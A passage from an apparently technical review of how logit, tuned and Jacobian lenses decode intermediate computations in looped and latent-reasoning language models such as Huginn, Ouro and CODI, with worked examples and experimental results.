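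This does not mean that the Thinking models understand a question less with every loop, because predicting the next word of a question is a different task from solving it. A model fine-tuned to write long solutions may use its later loops to prepare for the solution at the expense of predicting the question. The result does show that the last loop isn't always the best one to decode. For 3–11% of prompt tokens across the eight models, some earlier loop had the right token and the last one did not. However, a majority vote over the loops never beat the best single loop, so there was no simple way to recover these predictions.

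### A stable answer can still be wrong

Because the target for an answer token is the model's own final choice, a high share of early decisions is compatible with a model that is quickly and consistently wrong. Luo and Yu separate the two properties. Agreement compares the choice at an intermediate iteration with the final choice, while accuracy compares it with the correct answer. For Huginn on 128 MMLU questions, halfway through a run of 32 iterations, the counts were:

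| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same choice at iteration 16 | 40 | 68 |
| Different choice at iteration 16 | 4 | 16 |

The answer at iteration 16 matched the final answer on 108 questions (84%), but 68 of those 108 answers were wrong. Accuracy was slightly higher at iteration 16, with 46 right answers against 44 at the end. Stopping the model once its answer looked stable would save computation but wouldn't show whether the answer was correct.

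Luo and Yu also tested Ouro-1.4B on questions of this kind, where the answer is a single letter. Averaged over loops 1 to 3, its choice matched the final one on 69% of MMLU questions and 73% of ARC-Challenge questions. In Olszowiec and colleagues' tests, 76–89% of written answer tokens were already final after loop 1. The two studies differ in several ways, but the comparison suggests that Ouro settles on a prediction later when a token is hard.

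The stability of Huginn's answers across iterations also depends on the question format. Luo and Yu tested the model in two formats on 32 questions each from ARC-Challenge and MMLU. In one, the prompt listed the options and the model answered with a letter. In the other, the prompt left the options out, and they compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer. At iterations 8, 16 and 24, the letter differed from the final letter in 34% of cases on ARC-Challenge and 36% on MMLU, compared with 6% and 7% for full-text answers. The two formats led to the same final answer on only 10 of the 32 ARC-Challenge questions and 12 of the 32 MMLU questions. A claim that Huginn's answer stabilizes at a certain iteration therefore needs to specify the format.

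Scores can change a great deal under a stable answer. Suppose answer $a$ is ahead at iteration $t$. Let $g_b$ be its lead over a rival $b$, and let $u_b$ be the amount by which $b$ gains on $a$ by the last iteration. Then $a$ is still the sole winner at the end exactly when

$$u_b < g_b \quad \text{for every rival } b$$

A rival can gain a lot without overtaking, and a change that raises all the options equally has no effect on the order. Luo and Yu make this second kind of change visible by splitting the log-probability of each option $k$:

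$$\log p_{t,k} = \log M_t + \log \pi_{t,k}$$

Here $M_t$ is the total probability of all the options at iteration $t$, and $\pi_{t,k}$ is option $k$'s share of that total. For the ten digits in Huginn's arithmetic test, $M_t$ would track the rise in the digits' total probability, and the shares would show whether "6" or "7" is more probable.

When Huginn was tested on MMLU, about 78% of the squared change in its answer scores over four-iteration spans starting at iterations 4 to 7 was common to all four options, so it could not affect their order. In spans starting at iterations 24 to 27, only 26% was common, but the total change was more than 600 times smaller. On ARC-Challenge, the common share showed no clear shift.

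### Exit gates stop late

Ouro's exit gate shows when the model would stop, without any lens. An operator sets a threshold, and the model stops at the first loop where the accumulated exit probability reaches it.

Wang and Reid report average stopping probabilities of 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49 for loops 1 to 4. They conclude that Ouro would stop at loop 3 for a third of tokens, but an average probability is not a share of tokens. If every token had exactly these probabilities, the cumulative totals would be 0.03, 0.17, 0.51 and 1, so Ouro would stop at loop 3 for every token with a threshold of 0.5, and at loop 4 with a threshold of 0.6.

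The gate puts almost half its probability on loop 4, although loop 4 rarely changes the top token. Olszowiec and colleagues likewise found that the gates in the Ouro models fired 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the token was final, and the LoopUS gate fired 16.6 iterations after.

Ouro's training explains much of the delay. Zhu and colleagues trained the gate in a final stage with the rest of the model frozen. Its target probability of continuing was

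$$w = \sigma\big(50\,(I - 0.005)\big)$$

where $I$ is the amount by which the latest loop reduced the prediction loss (zero if the loss rose) and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a loop raises the probability of the correct token from 0.90 to 0.95. The top token stays the same, but the loss falls by 0.054, so the target for continuing is 0.92. Even when the loss does not fall at all, the target is still 0.44. The gate therefore learns to continue while confidence is growing, and a late exit isn't a sign that the model is still working through steps.

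Simple stopping rules do about as well as the gate. Popescu and colleagues compared the gate with rules that stop when the prediction is confident enough or the hidden state has nearly stopped moving. They tested both Ouro sizes on six benchmarks, using separate validation questions to choose the best rule for each of the 12 combinations. The chosen rule was more accurate than the gate in five cases, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing sensible endings for short passages, Ouro-1.4B scored 72.8% with the gate at 3.94 loops and 72.9% with a simple rule at 3.13. Most of the accuracy differences were small and came from single runs, so they don't show that the rules are better. The results do suggest that the gate has learned little about when to stop beyond what can be judged from the prediction's confidence and the hidden state's movement.

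Training with a gate hurt the small arithmetic models. As in Ouro's pretraining, the gate's probabilities also weighted each loop's loss. With the early-weighted prior, models with a linear gate needed 2.8 loops on average to reach 95% accuracy and never reached 98%. Models with fixed loss weights and a confidence rule needed 1.4 loops to reach 95% and 1.5 to reach 98%.

To find the cause, Popescu and colleagues froze the models trained with fixed weights and those trained with a gate, then fitted new gates to their hidden states. The new gates worked well on the fixed-weight models but brought no improvement on the others. The problem therefore lay mainly in the predictions that joint training had produced at each loop, which a better stopping rule could not fix. Ouro's gate is competitive with simple rules, but nobody can tell from the finished models whether fixed weights would have given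 Ouro better early predictions.

### Contrasting the first loop with the last

The early predictions contain useful information even when the last one is better. Liu and colleagues' decoding method, which pushes the final scores further from the first iteration's, helps Ouro as well as Huginn. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking made 16 attempts per problem and answered correctly in 61.88% of them without the method and 73.33% with it.

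Suppose the final scores are 2.1 for "6" and 2.0 for "7", while the first loop's scores were 1.5 and 0.5. Both tokens have risen, but "7" has risen more. With a contrast strength of 0.3, the new scores are

$$\text{"6"}: 2.1 + 0.3\,(2.1 - 1.5) = 2.28, \qquad \text{"7"}: 2.0 + 0.3\,(2.0 - 0.5) = 2.45$$

and "7" wins. The method works if the tokens that rise fastest over the loops are more likely to be right than the final scores alone imply. Moving the scores the other way, towards the first loop, always lowered accuracy.

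Nearly all the benefit came from close decisions. Liu and colleagues sorted ARC-Challenge questions by the gap between the model's two best options. In four models, the contrast added 6.4 to 13.3 points on the fifth of questions with the smallest gaps and at most 0.4 points on the fifth with the largest. It changed only 5.8–14.9% of answers overall. This supports the point about easy tokens, since later iterations can matter a lot at a few uncertain positions while most top tokens never change.

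The Thinking models' first loop predicts the words of a question better than their last, but the AIME result shows that moving further from the first loop gives better solutions. The later loops apparently add something useful for writing an answer, even though it makes the question harder to predict.

Gradual refinement explains the gain if the model stops slightly short of its best answer and the contrast moves it further in the same direction. A latent chain of thought could also produce the gain. If the first loop favoured the intermediate result, "6", and the last loop had not fully suppressed it, subtracting the first loop's scores would help "7" win. Checking which tokens the contrast pushes down in arithmetic problems could help separate these explanations. If those tokens were mostly each problem's own intermediate results, rather than other plausible digits, the first loop would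 probably be computing a step.

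## What Jacobian lenses recover, and how far they reach

If a calculation starts and finishes within one Ouro loop, the logit lens may decode only its answer at the loop's end. To examine the layers within the loop, Wang and Reid used a Jacobian lens, which maps a hidden state to a later layer that the output head can decode. The map is computed from the model's derivatives rather than trained.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*. They wanted to find concepts that an ordinary transformer represents in its middle layers and could express in words, whether or not those concepts appear in its output.

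### A map made from derivatives

A derivative measures how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. Hidden states contain thousands of numbers, so there is one derivative for each pairing of a number in an earlier state with a number in a later state. The matrix of all these derivatives is the Jacobian. With $h_v$ for the state after layer $v$ and $h_t$ for the state after a later target layer $t$, the lens is

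$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right], \qquad \text{JacobianLens}_v(h_v) = \text{RMSNorm}(J_v h_v)\,W_U$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many passages of text and many token positions. Through attention, a change at one position can also affect later positions, and the average includes those effects. A reading can therefore contain words that the model is likely to produce further on, as well as the next token.

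In the earlier rotation example, the model turned the state (2, 1) into (−1, 2), and a later layer turned it back. The derivative of that later layer is the matrix that undoes the rotation, so a Jacobian lens decodes "6" correctly without any training. But it has no equivalent of the tuned lens's offset $b$, because the derivative of a constant is zero. It can therefore correct a change of directions but not the missing constant that Belrose and colleagues found in ordinary models.

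A tuned lens learns whichever map best predicts the output, so it may jump from "6" to "7". Gurnee and colleagues' objection, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) summarise it in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, is that such training picks up correlations instead of causes. But measuring causes does not by itself prevent the jump. In (2×3)+1, pushing the state towards "6" should raise the score of "7", because the model goes on to add 1. What protects the intermediate result is the averaging. Suppose a small push towards "6" has these effects on the final scores (the numbers are invented):

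| Rest of the problem | "6" | "7" | "8" | "9" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| + 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| + 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| + 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The answer gains most in each problem, but "6" gains most when averaged across problems. A Jacobian lens fitted only to problems that end in "+ 1" would rank "7" first, as a tuned lens might.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $u$ of length 1,

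$$\|J_v u\| = a(u)\,\rho_\tau(u)\,\rho_c(u)$$

Here $a$ is the average strength of the direction's effect in individual cases. $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$, which both lie between 0 and 1, measure how consistent the effect is across later token positions and across contexts, respectively. In the table, $\rho_c$ is 0.68, and its reduction from 1 comes entirely from the answers. The formula favours concepts that influence many later words in a similar way, such as the topic of a document. A country probably does this more than a 6 used in only one step of a sum, so the lens may be worse at finding intermediate results in arithmetic than in factual questions.

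*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) relates the averaged Jacobian to ordinary regression. If hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution, the averaged Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear fit from a state to the final-layer states that follow it. Ostrow and colleagues object that real hidden states are far from Gaussian, because a few of their entries can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues include an error term for this, and another for the curvature that no linear map can reproduce. On the ordinary model Qwen3-8B, both errors grew with the distance between the source and target layers, which matters for a model that runs 192 layers per token.

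The Jacobian lens does not always improve on simpler lenses. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens beat it at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The logit lens first worked well on GPT-2, so the Jacobian lens may have had little to correct there. Wang and Reid found that the Jacobian lens did better in the middle of Qwen3.6-27B. At layer 36, it gave the actual next token an average probability of 0.019, against 0.003 for the logit lens.

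### Why a single target fails

Wang and Reid fitted their maps on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens, with a separate map for every unrolled layer before the target. They left out the first 16 positions of each passage, where states tend to be atypical. The method needs one backward pass for each number in the state, or 5,280 per passage for Huginn. It can also fail on Huginn without raising an error, because the model's code can run all the iterations without tracking gradients, which makes every derivative through them zero.

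When the Jacobian lens had the model's last layer as its only target, as it would for an ordinary transformer, Ouro's first three loops decoded to punctuation. With targets added at the ends of those loops, the same states decoded to meaningful words from loop 2 on.

Part of the problem is that the averaged map weakens with distance. Wang and Reid measure a map's overall strength on a scale where a map that leaves the state unchanged scores 1. In Ouro, the averaged map scored 1.24 one layer before its target but only 0.13 to 0.3 when the target was more than a loop away, because the derivatives from different prompts increasingly cancelled. A weak map can still carry a specific concept, so they also used the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is" to test whether "Italy", which the prompt doesn't mention, was still decodable after mapping. They had confirmed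 separately that the states at both ends of the map represented Italy.

| Map | Layers apart | Match to the whole target state (cosine) | "Italy" survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B, middle layers to the end | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
| Ouro-2.6B, within a loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro-2.6B, from loop 2 to loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

The map across Ouro's loop boundary preserves the overall state better than the Qwen map does, but it loses "Italy". Wang and Reid attribute the loss to per-loop supervision, which requires each new loop to convert the decodable loop-end state back into its own internal format. This conversion is nonlinear, so no single averaged matrix reproduces it.

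They describe the concept as destroyed at the boundary and derived again in the next loop, but "destroyed" is too strong if it means that the information disappears. Ouro doesn't receive the prompt again after loop 1, so any information loop 3 uses to derive Italy must pass through the states at the end of loop 2, at some token position. Those states could contain the country in a different form, or just the clue about the boot. The failed map shows only that "Italy" doesn't cross the boundary along a direction that works for all prompts.

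Huginn has no supervised boundary between iterations, and there the limit is distance alone. Each lens decodes reliably only in the one or two iterations before its target. Wang and Reid showed this with a single run of 16 iterations on the prompt about the country famous for sushi. They number iterations from zero, so their steps 2 and 3 are the third and fourth iterations. Counting from one:

| Target of the lens | Iterations where "Tokyo" ranks first |
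| --- | --- |
| End of iteration 4 | 3 and 4 |
| End of iteration 8 | 8 |
| End of iteration 12 | 11 and 12 |
| End of the coda | 15 and 16 |

The first three of these lenses recover "Tokyo" more than ten iterations before the fourth does. Anyone who used only the fourth would wrongly conclude that Huginn reaches the answer just before it finishes.

Multiplying several short maps together does not extend the reach in Huginn. Suppose two consecutive stretches of layers each multiply a signal by +1 for half of the prompts and by −1 for the other half, with the same split both times. The signs cancel, so the signal arrives intact for every prompt, but each stretch averages to zero across prompts, and so the product of the averages is zero too. Something like this happens in Huginn, where the product of two averaged maps matched the direct map with a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.84. In Ouro, products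 of maps that met at a loop end matched at 0.94 to 1.00. Long maps therefore take little compute for Ouro, but they lose "Italy" just as the direct ones do.

### Maps that repeat, and a trend that was not there

To compare maps from different iterations, Wang and Reid treated each of Huginn's matrices as a list of 27.9 million numbers and measured the cosine between lists. They paired layers at the same distance from their targets. For example, they paired R2 in iteration 7, whose target is the end of iteration 8, with R2 in iteration 11, whose target is the end of iteration 12. The cosine was 0.9991 for layers matched this way and fell to 0.43 when the pairing was off by one iteration.

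Shared weights only partly explain why Huginn's maps coincide, because the derivative of a nonlinear layer also depends on the state that enters it. Ouro shares its weights in the same way, but its average similarity at matching distances was only 0.885. Huginn's maps probably coincide because its inputs also repeat. The same encoded prompt enters at every iteration, and by iteration 8 many states are close to the repeating cycle that Blayney and colleagues described. Ouro's states keep drifting, although its last two loops had a similarity of 0.988, well above its average.

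The reported comparison is only between targets at iterations 8 and 12. The first few iterations, where the state changes most and an intermediate result would probably first appear, might need their own maps.

The limited reach of each lens also produced a false trend. Wang and Reid asked the models what the largest land animal eats and counted how often relevant words appeared among the top eight tokens at each layer and position. With four targets in Huginn, the count rose with depth, as if the model were gathering concepts over its iterations. But the earlier layers were on average further from a target than the later ones. Adding a target at the end of every remaining iteration raised the total from 638 to 1,622, reduced the number of layers with no relevant words from 32 to zero, and mostly removed the rise. The count was 21 in the first iteration's worth of layers and stayed between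 86 and 108 in the middle of the run. The only other large increase was in the coda, where the count reached 343.

A flat count of relevant words is evidence against steady accumulation, but it provides little evidence for or against ordered steps. If "7" replaced "6" in the readings, the count would stay the same.

### Intermediate concept or early answer?

In Ouro, Wang and Reid read layers 24 to 40 of each loop, between half and five-sixths of the way through. Barez and colleagues report a similar zone for an ordinary model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth. The four clearest cases differ in what they show:

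| Question | Model | Decoded words | Type of result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currency of the boot-shaped country | Ouro | "boots", "footwear" and "shoe" in loop 1, "Italy" from loop 2 | a clue, then an intermediate concept |
| 47 + 38 | Ouro | "eighty" at the end of loop 2, the answer in the middle layers only in loop 4 | part of the answer, or an estimate |
| Currency of the country with the Eiffel Tower | Huginn | "French" by iteration 4 | unclear |
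| Capital of the country famous for sushi | Huginn | "Tokyo" from iteration 3 or 4 | the answer |

The Italy case is the best evidence for a latent chain of thought in either model. "Italy" is not in the prompt and is not the answer, but a person solving the riddle would have to think of it. It also comes after the words for the literal boot, so two stages appear in the expected order. The third stage, in which "euro" or "lira" would rise after "Italy", is missing, so the case doesn't show that Ouro gets from the country to the currency in a later step. The lens also includes effects on later tokens, so "Italy" could appear simply because the model's state makes it more likely to mention the country later in its reply.

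A chat version of the riddle asked which currency the country used before 2002, and Ouro correctly answered "the Italian lira". Wang and Reid counted how often each concept made a sizeable contribution to the state. From loop to loop, "Italy" rose from 177 to 390, while the wrong answer, "euro", peaked at 259 in loop 2 and fell to 188. Ouro may have rejected one candidate in favour of the other, but some of the rise may come from writing the answer, because the counts cover the reply as well as the prompt and the reply contains the word "Italian". Huginn wrongly answered that the currency was the euro, and the lens showed almost no trace of Italy at any of Huginn's 67 layers. This is consistent with the models needing the intermediate concept, but the comparison covers only one question and two models.

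The sum is weaker evidence because "eighty" could be a rough estimate or the first word of "eighty-five", the correct answer written in words. Either way, the model did not need to compute 80 as a separate result and then use it. "French" is also ambiguous, since it could stand for the country or begin the phrase "French franc".

"Tokyo" is the answer. The intermediate concept would be "Japan", which might appear earlier in the prompt. In *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, a Jacobian lens applied to an ordinary model decoded "Japan" at the word "sushi", two words before the end of a similar prompt. A useful test for Huginn would track "Japan" at that word and "Tokyo" at the end of the prompt, to see whether "Japan" appears first.

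Huginn may also have reached "Tokyo" earlier than the lenses show. The earliest of the four lenses had its target at the end of iteration 4 and a reach of about two iterations, so it could read back only to roughly iteration 3. The choice of lens also affects when an answer first appears. In the sushi example from the R-lens post, the Jacobian lens first showed "Japan" at layer 14. The R-lens, which changes how the backward pass treats normalisation and feed-forward parts so that errors build up less, showed it at layer 2. That is 12 layers earlier, the length of three full iterations of Huginn.

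Other refinements also find more intermediate concepts. When Yan and colleagues kept only the fifth of position pairs with the strongest effects on each other, their measure of how widely the lens shows known intermediate concepts rose from 18.7 to 22.1 on Qwen3-8B. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe the J++-lens, which averages the Jacobian separately over groups of similar states and then weights the groups. Its developers chose the weights so that the lens would display the hidden middle step of sample questions. This biases the lens toward finding middle steps, the opposite of the tuned lens's bias. If a J++-lens showed "6" before "7" in Huginn, that would therefore be weaker evidence than the same result from a tuned lens.

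Longer reach and cleaner early readings would be most useful in looped models, but the published tests of these refinements are on ordinary transformers. No version can detect content that has no current influence on the target, because the lens is built from those influences.

### Cutting off or swapping the prompt

"Tokyo" stays decodable from iteration 3 or 4 to the end, so Huginn might store the answer once and carry it along, or it might repeatedly recompute it from the re-injected prompt. The maps hint at recomputation. Those from the core layers fade to less than 0.06 on the strength scale within four or five iterations, whereas the map from the second prelude layer stays between 0.54 and 0.77 however far away the target is.

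Wang and Reid tested this by interfering with the re-injected prompt while leaving the recurrent state alone. In one experiment, they weakened the prompt's encoding from a chosen iteration onwards. At three-quarters of its normal strength, at least seven of the eight prompts kept their original next token. At a quarter or less, none did, even when the weakening covered only the last four of 16 iterations. When they removed the encoding completely after eight iterations, the answer's median rank under the lens worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one iteration and then to about 40,000, no better than chance.

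A stored answer should have survived longer than that. However, the model was never trained with missing or faint prompts, and the unfamiliar input may have disrupted a stored answer that would otherwise have lasted. This is a real concern because every prompt failed at quarter strength, even though multiplying an encoding by 0.25 preserves all of its information.

The second experiment avoids the problem by giving Huginn a normal prompt throughout. Partway through a run, Wang and Reid replaced the prompt's encoding with the encoding of another prompt, which had the same length but differed in one word. They used three pairs of prompts, swapped them in both directions, and varied the iteration at which the swap started. In all 30 runs the final output changed to the new prompt's answer, even when only four iterations remained. The old answer faded within about two iterations of the swap,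 and the new one came close to rank 1 within about four.

In effect, the swap starts Huginn from another prompt's state instead of from random noise. Geiping and colleagues designed the model to reach the same result from any starting point, and here it does. So "Tokyo" remains readable for more than ten iterations mostly because the model keeps recomputing it from the prompt. Its persistence isn't evidence of a long line of reasoning or of a result stored for later use.

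The swap also roughly indicates how much sequential work these questions need. Four iterations, or 16 core layers, were enough to get from the wrong state to the right answer. The true figure could be somewhat higher, since the paired prompts differed by only one word and the old state may have contained reusable parts. Harder questions can take longer, and in Huginn the boot riddle's answer appeared late and only weakly.

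A short latent chain of thought would still be possible within these limits. If traces of earlier work last about two iterations, Huginn could compute 6 in one iteration and use it in the next, but it would have to keep regenerating any result it needed much later. An intermediate result might then stay readable long after the model first used it. In tests like Lu and colleagues', the iterations at which "6" and "7" first appear are therefore the informative ones, and a "6" that still ranks highly at iteration 16 need not mean that the model is still working on the sum.

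## Models in which intermediate steps can be read

The clearest sequences of intermediate steps decoded so far come from looped transformers far smaller than Huginn or Ouro. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained three-layer models on puzzles with known intermediate results and used the logit lens to decode those results one after another. Researchers have also used lenses to decode intermediate results from CODI, a language model that reasons in vectors instead of words, but the evidence there is more mixed.

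### Puzzles with known steps

Each puzzle gives a starting state $s_0$ and a list of operators $o_1, \dots, o_H$, and asks for the final state:

$$s_k = T_{o_k}(s_{k-1}), \qquad k = 1, \dots, H$$

In the polynomial task, each operator is a number $x_k$, and the next state is $s_{k-1}x_k + 1$ modulo a fixed $M$. In the finite-state task, each operator selects one of 8 or 16 lookup tables. In the knowledge-graph task, the states are entities and the operators are relations between them. Every state is a single token. The prompt contains only the starting state and the operators, so the model has to learn the tables and the graph during training.

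The training loss covered only the final state, and the training puzzles had at most 11 steps. Liang and colleagues compared two existing designs, which they call MR-Loop and DR-Loop. With $B$ for the three shared layers, $e$ for the embedded prompt and $h^{(t)}$ for the states after iteration $t$,

$$\text{MR-Loop: } h^{(t+1)} = B\big(h^{(t)} + e\big), \qquad \text{DR-Loop: } h^{(t+1)} = B\big(h^{(t)}\big)$$

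MR-Loop re-injects the prompt at every iteration, as Huginn does. It runs one iteration for each token of the puzzle and answers at an equals sign placed at the end. DR-Loop receives the prompt once, as Ouro does. Its iteration count varied at random between two and eight in training, and it answers at a padding token after the prompt. The designs also differ in normalisation, masking and output head, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of re-injection.

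### One path through the graph

Suppose the graph contains the facts that Ann's boss is Ben, Ben's doctor is Cleo, and Cleo's neighbour is Dev. (The real graphs link 100 arbitrary entities.) The prompt is "Ann, boss, doctor, neighbour" and the answer is "Dev". The two models hold the intermediate entities in different places:

| | "Ben" | "Cleo" | "Dev" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MR-Loop | at the equals sign, after iteration 1 | at the equals sign, after iteration 2 | at the equals sign, after iteration 3 |
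| DR-Loop | at "boss" | at "doctor" | at "neighbour", then at the answer position |

In MR-Loop, the equals sign works like a register. At each iteration it attends to the next relation, applies it to the entity it holds, and overwrites that entity with the result. Liang and colleagues tested 32 paths of 14 relations, three more than the longest path in training. The lens's top token at the equals sign was the correct next entity every time, but at the neighbouring relation positions it was almost never correct. Lu and colleagues hoped to find this pattern in Huginn, with each result replacing the previous one at the answer position.

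DR-Loop instead leaves each entity at the relation that produced it, and the chain grows from left to right. On paths of 14 relations, the average probability of the correct entity peaked at 0.95 to 1.00 for the first 11 entities and at 0.90 to 0.92 for the next two. On longer paths, the chain had reached the fifth relation after three iterations, the eleventh after seven and the sixteenth after twelve, so one iteration does not correspond to one step.

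A lens applied only at DR-Loop's last position would show the answer but miss this chain. Reading every position after the last iteration can also miss intermediate entities, because they can become harder to decode in later iterations. Liang and colleagues trained two more DR-Loop models on other graphs. After 15 iterations, the lens gave the correct entities at the first 13 relations an average probability of 0.909 in one model and 0.067 in the other. The second model's intermediate entities had been easy to decode earlier in the run, and it got more final answers right than the first, 95.3% against 82.8%.

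DR-Loop's design comes from *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026), which found the same placement on questions with two relations, where the linking entity appears at the first relation. The paper also followed one model through training. At first the model answered its training questions correctly although the lens could not reliably decode the linking entity, which suggests that the model had memorised the answers. Much later, the linking entity became decodable, with the answer following in deeper layers. Whether a lens can decode a step can therefore depend on how long the model has trained, even with the same architecture and task.

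### Swapping a state redirects the rest of the path

To test whether the decoded entities affect later steps, Liang and colleagues replaced a state partway through a run with the state from another puzzle. Suppose MR-Loop holds "Ben" at the equals sign and is about to apply "doctor". If the researchers swap in a state that holds "Eve", the next entity should be Eve's doctor. On paths of 19 relations, the lens decoded the predicted entity in 100% of cases at step 5, 93.8% at step 11 and 95.2% at step 14.

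The experiment on DR-Loop used 64 puzzles with 14 relations, each paired with a donor puzzle that had the same relations but a different starting entity. From the third iteration onwards, the donor's state replaced the original state at position 5. The final answer changed to the donor's in 47 of the 64 cases (73.4%) and stayed the same in eight. Since the undisturbed model answered only 85.9% of these puzzles correctly, 73.4% is close to the most that such a swap could achieve. The same swap worked in only 51.6% and 50.0% of cases in the two additional models.

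A swap transfers the whole state, including anything it holds besides the entity. As a control, Liang and colleagues swapped in states from puzzles that had reached the same entity by another route. Ideally this would change nothing, but the probability of the correct next entity fell from 0.745 to 0.344. It fell to 0.038 when the entity was different. Part of the drop therefore comes from the swap itself. But in most cases, swapping in a different entity produced the one predicted answer out of 100 entities, which disruption from the swap alone would not do.

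MR-Loop's decoded path also shows where the model goes wrong. On 64 fresh paths of 19 relations, the lens decoded a wrong entity within the first 18 steps of 21 paths, and only one of those ended in the right answer. Of the 43 paths without such an error, 41 ended in the right answer. A monitor that checked the decoded entities against the graph would therefore have predicted 20 of the 22 failures. At 29 relations, all 64 decoded paths contained an error and none of the final answers were correct.

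### Correct answers without every step

On some tasks the models answer correctly even though the lens does not recover the full sequence. Liang and colleagues attribute this to operations that make part of the history irrelevant, an idea from *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, an earlier study of CODI.

Take the polynomial task with modulus 50, a starting state of 7 and the multipliers 3, 10 and 4. The states are

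$$7 \;\to\; 7 \times 3 + 1 = 22 \;\to\; 22 \times 10 + 1 \equiv 21 \;\to\; 21 \times 4 + 1 \equiv 35$$

The third state would still be 21 if the second were 27 instead of 22, because 271 also leaves a remainder of 21. The same holds for every second state that ends in 2 or 7, so a model can reach 35 without ever settling on 22. Of the multipliers from 1 to 49, 29 merge states like this. With a prime modulus such as 11, no multiplier from 1 to 10 merges states, so a model that loses track of the state can't recover.

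The lens results broadly follow this distinction. In MR-Loop, the lenses decode nearly complete sequences of intermediate states on the graph, on finite-state tasks whose tables never merge states, and on the polynomial task with modulus 11. With modulus 50, MR-Loop still solves puzzles longer than those in training, but the correct states become clear only near the end. DR-Loop also solves several tasks with merging operations, even though many of its intermediate states remain hard to decode. The shortcut also seems to make the tasks easier to learn, since MR-Loop generalized to longer puzzles with all five composite moduli but with only one of the three primes.

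A faint reading does not prove that the model skipped a step. If the model stored only that the second state ends in 2 or 7, ten numbers would fit, and a lens that spread its probability evenly over them would assign 22 a probability of only 0.1. The model would still have all the information it needed, but no single token would represent it.

### CODI adds positions instead of repeating layers

An ordinary language model turns its last hidden state into a token, then embeds that token as the next input. For six latent steps, CODI instead passes the last layer's hidden state through a small trained network and uses the result as the next input, without producing a token. A marker then ends the latent phase, and the model writes its answer.

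CODI spreads its extra computation over several positions, whereas Huginn loops within the computation of one token, and each iteration replaces the state left by the one before. Each of CODI's latent steps occupies a new position and runs through the layers once, and later positions can attend to it as they would to a written token. A lens can therefore decode each step separately at its own position, using the last layer, where the output head normally operates.

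*CODI* (2025), which introduced the model, defines the training objective as a weighted sum of three losses. The same parameters serve as both teacher and student. One loss trains the teacher to write out a solution, and another trains the student to answer after the latent steps. The third pulls the student's hidden state just before the answer towards the teacher's. The objective doesn't specify what any latent step should contain, but training the same parameters to write solutions in words probably keeps the latent states close to a form that the output head can decode.

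### Where the two lenses disagree on CODI

In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues trained a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B and tested it on word problems like those in GSM8K. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The solution is 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens decoded "8" at the third latent vector and "16" at the fifth. Across 1,000 problems built from 20 templates, the two intermediate values had high probability at these positions, even when the model answered incorrectly.

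The final answer did not appear in the latent vectors. Cywinski and colleagues attribute this to the written solutions used in training, which left out the last step. Most of the other vectors decoded to low-probability tokens that were hard to interpret.

An informal follow-up in a series of blog posts applied tuned lenses to this model and this problem. The logit lens again gave 8 and 16. The correct answer is 24, but a tuned lens fitted on 500 GSM8K samples also gave "10" at several latent steps, which the posts present as the final answer that the logit lens had missed. The number 10 is 3 + 5 + 2, the result of adding two recruits in total instead of two per member. If the model answered 10, the tuned lens showed its mistake early, which would fit that lens's bias towards the final output. If the model answered 24, the "10" was a rejected candidate or an artefact of the lens.

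The lens's output also depended on the data used to fit it. Translators fitted only on latent steps 3 and 5 did not show the 10, but those fitted on steps 1, 3 and 5 did. Translators fitted on the even steps produced mostly words and line breaks, while those fitted on the odd steps produced numbers, including before the latent reasoning began. Fitting on CODI's own latent states worked worse overall than fitting on ordinary text.

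Overfitting is a likely cause. A full translator for this model has about 4.2 million parameters per layer, and 500 problems with six latent steps each would provide only 3,000 states to train it on. Belrose and colleagues trained theirs on about 65 million tokens.

The posts are also hard to reconcile on what each step holds. On the team problem the "10" appeared at odd steps, but across many problems the final answer was most often among the top tokens at steps 2 and 4. Some of the discrepancy may come from how the steps are numbered. CODI produces its first latent vector at the marker that opens the latent phase, so the third and fifth vectors are numbered 2 and 4 if the count starts at zero.

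### Larger tests of CODI

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, looked for whole solutions instead of single values. They took the top ten tokens at each latent step and worked backwards from the answer, checking that each number in the solution appeared before the result computed from it. For the two CODI models, one based on GPT-2 and one on Llama, they found a complete valid solution in roughly two-thirds of correctly answered problems when numbers from the question counted as already available. Otherwise, the figure was 8% to 17%, because CODI's latent steps usually hold results but not the numbers used to compute them.

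A solution could appear by chance among ten tokens at each of several steps, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for solutions to other problems of the same length. Even the best of five such solutions turned up only 2–8% of the time. The lens was therefore finding content specific to each problem. But they warn that CODI may be easy to decode because its training included written solutions.

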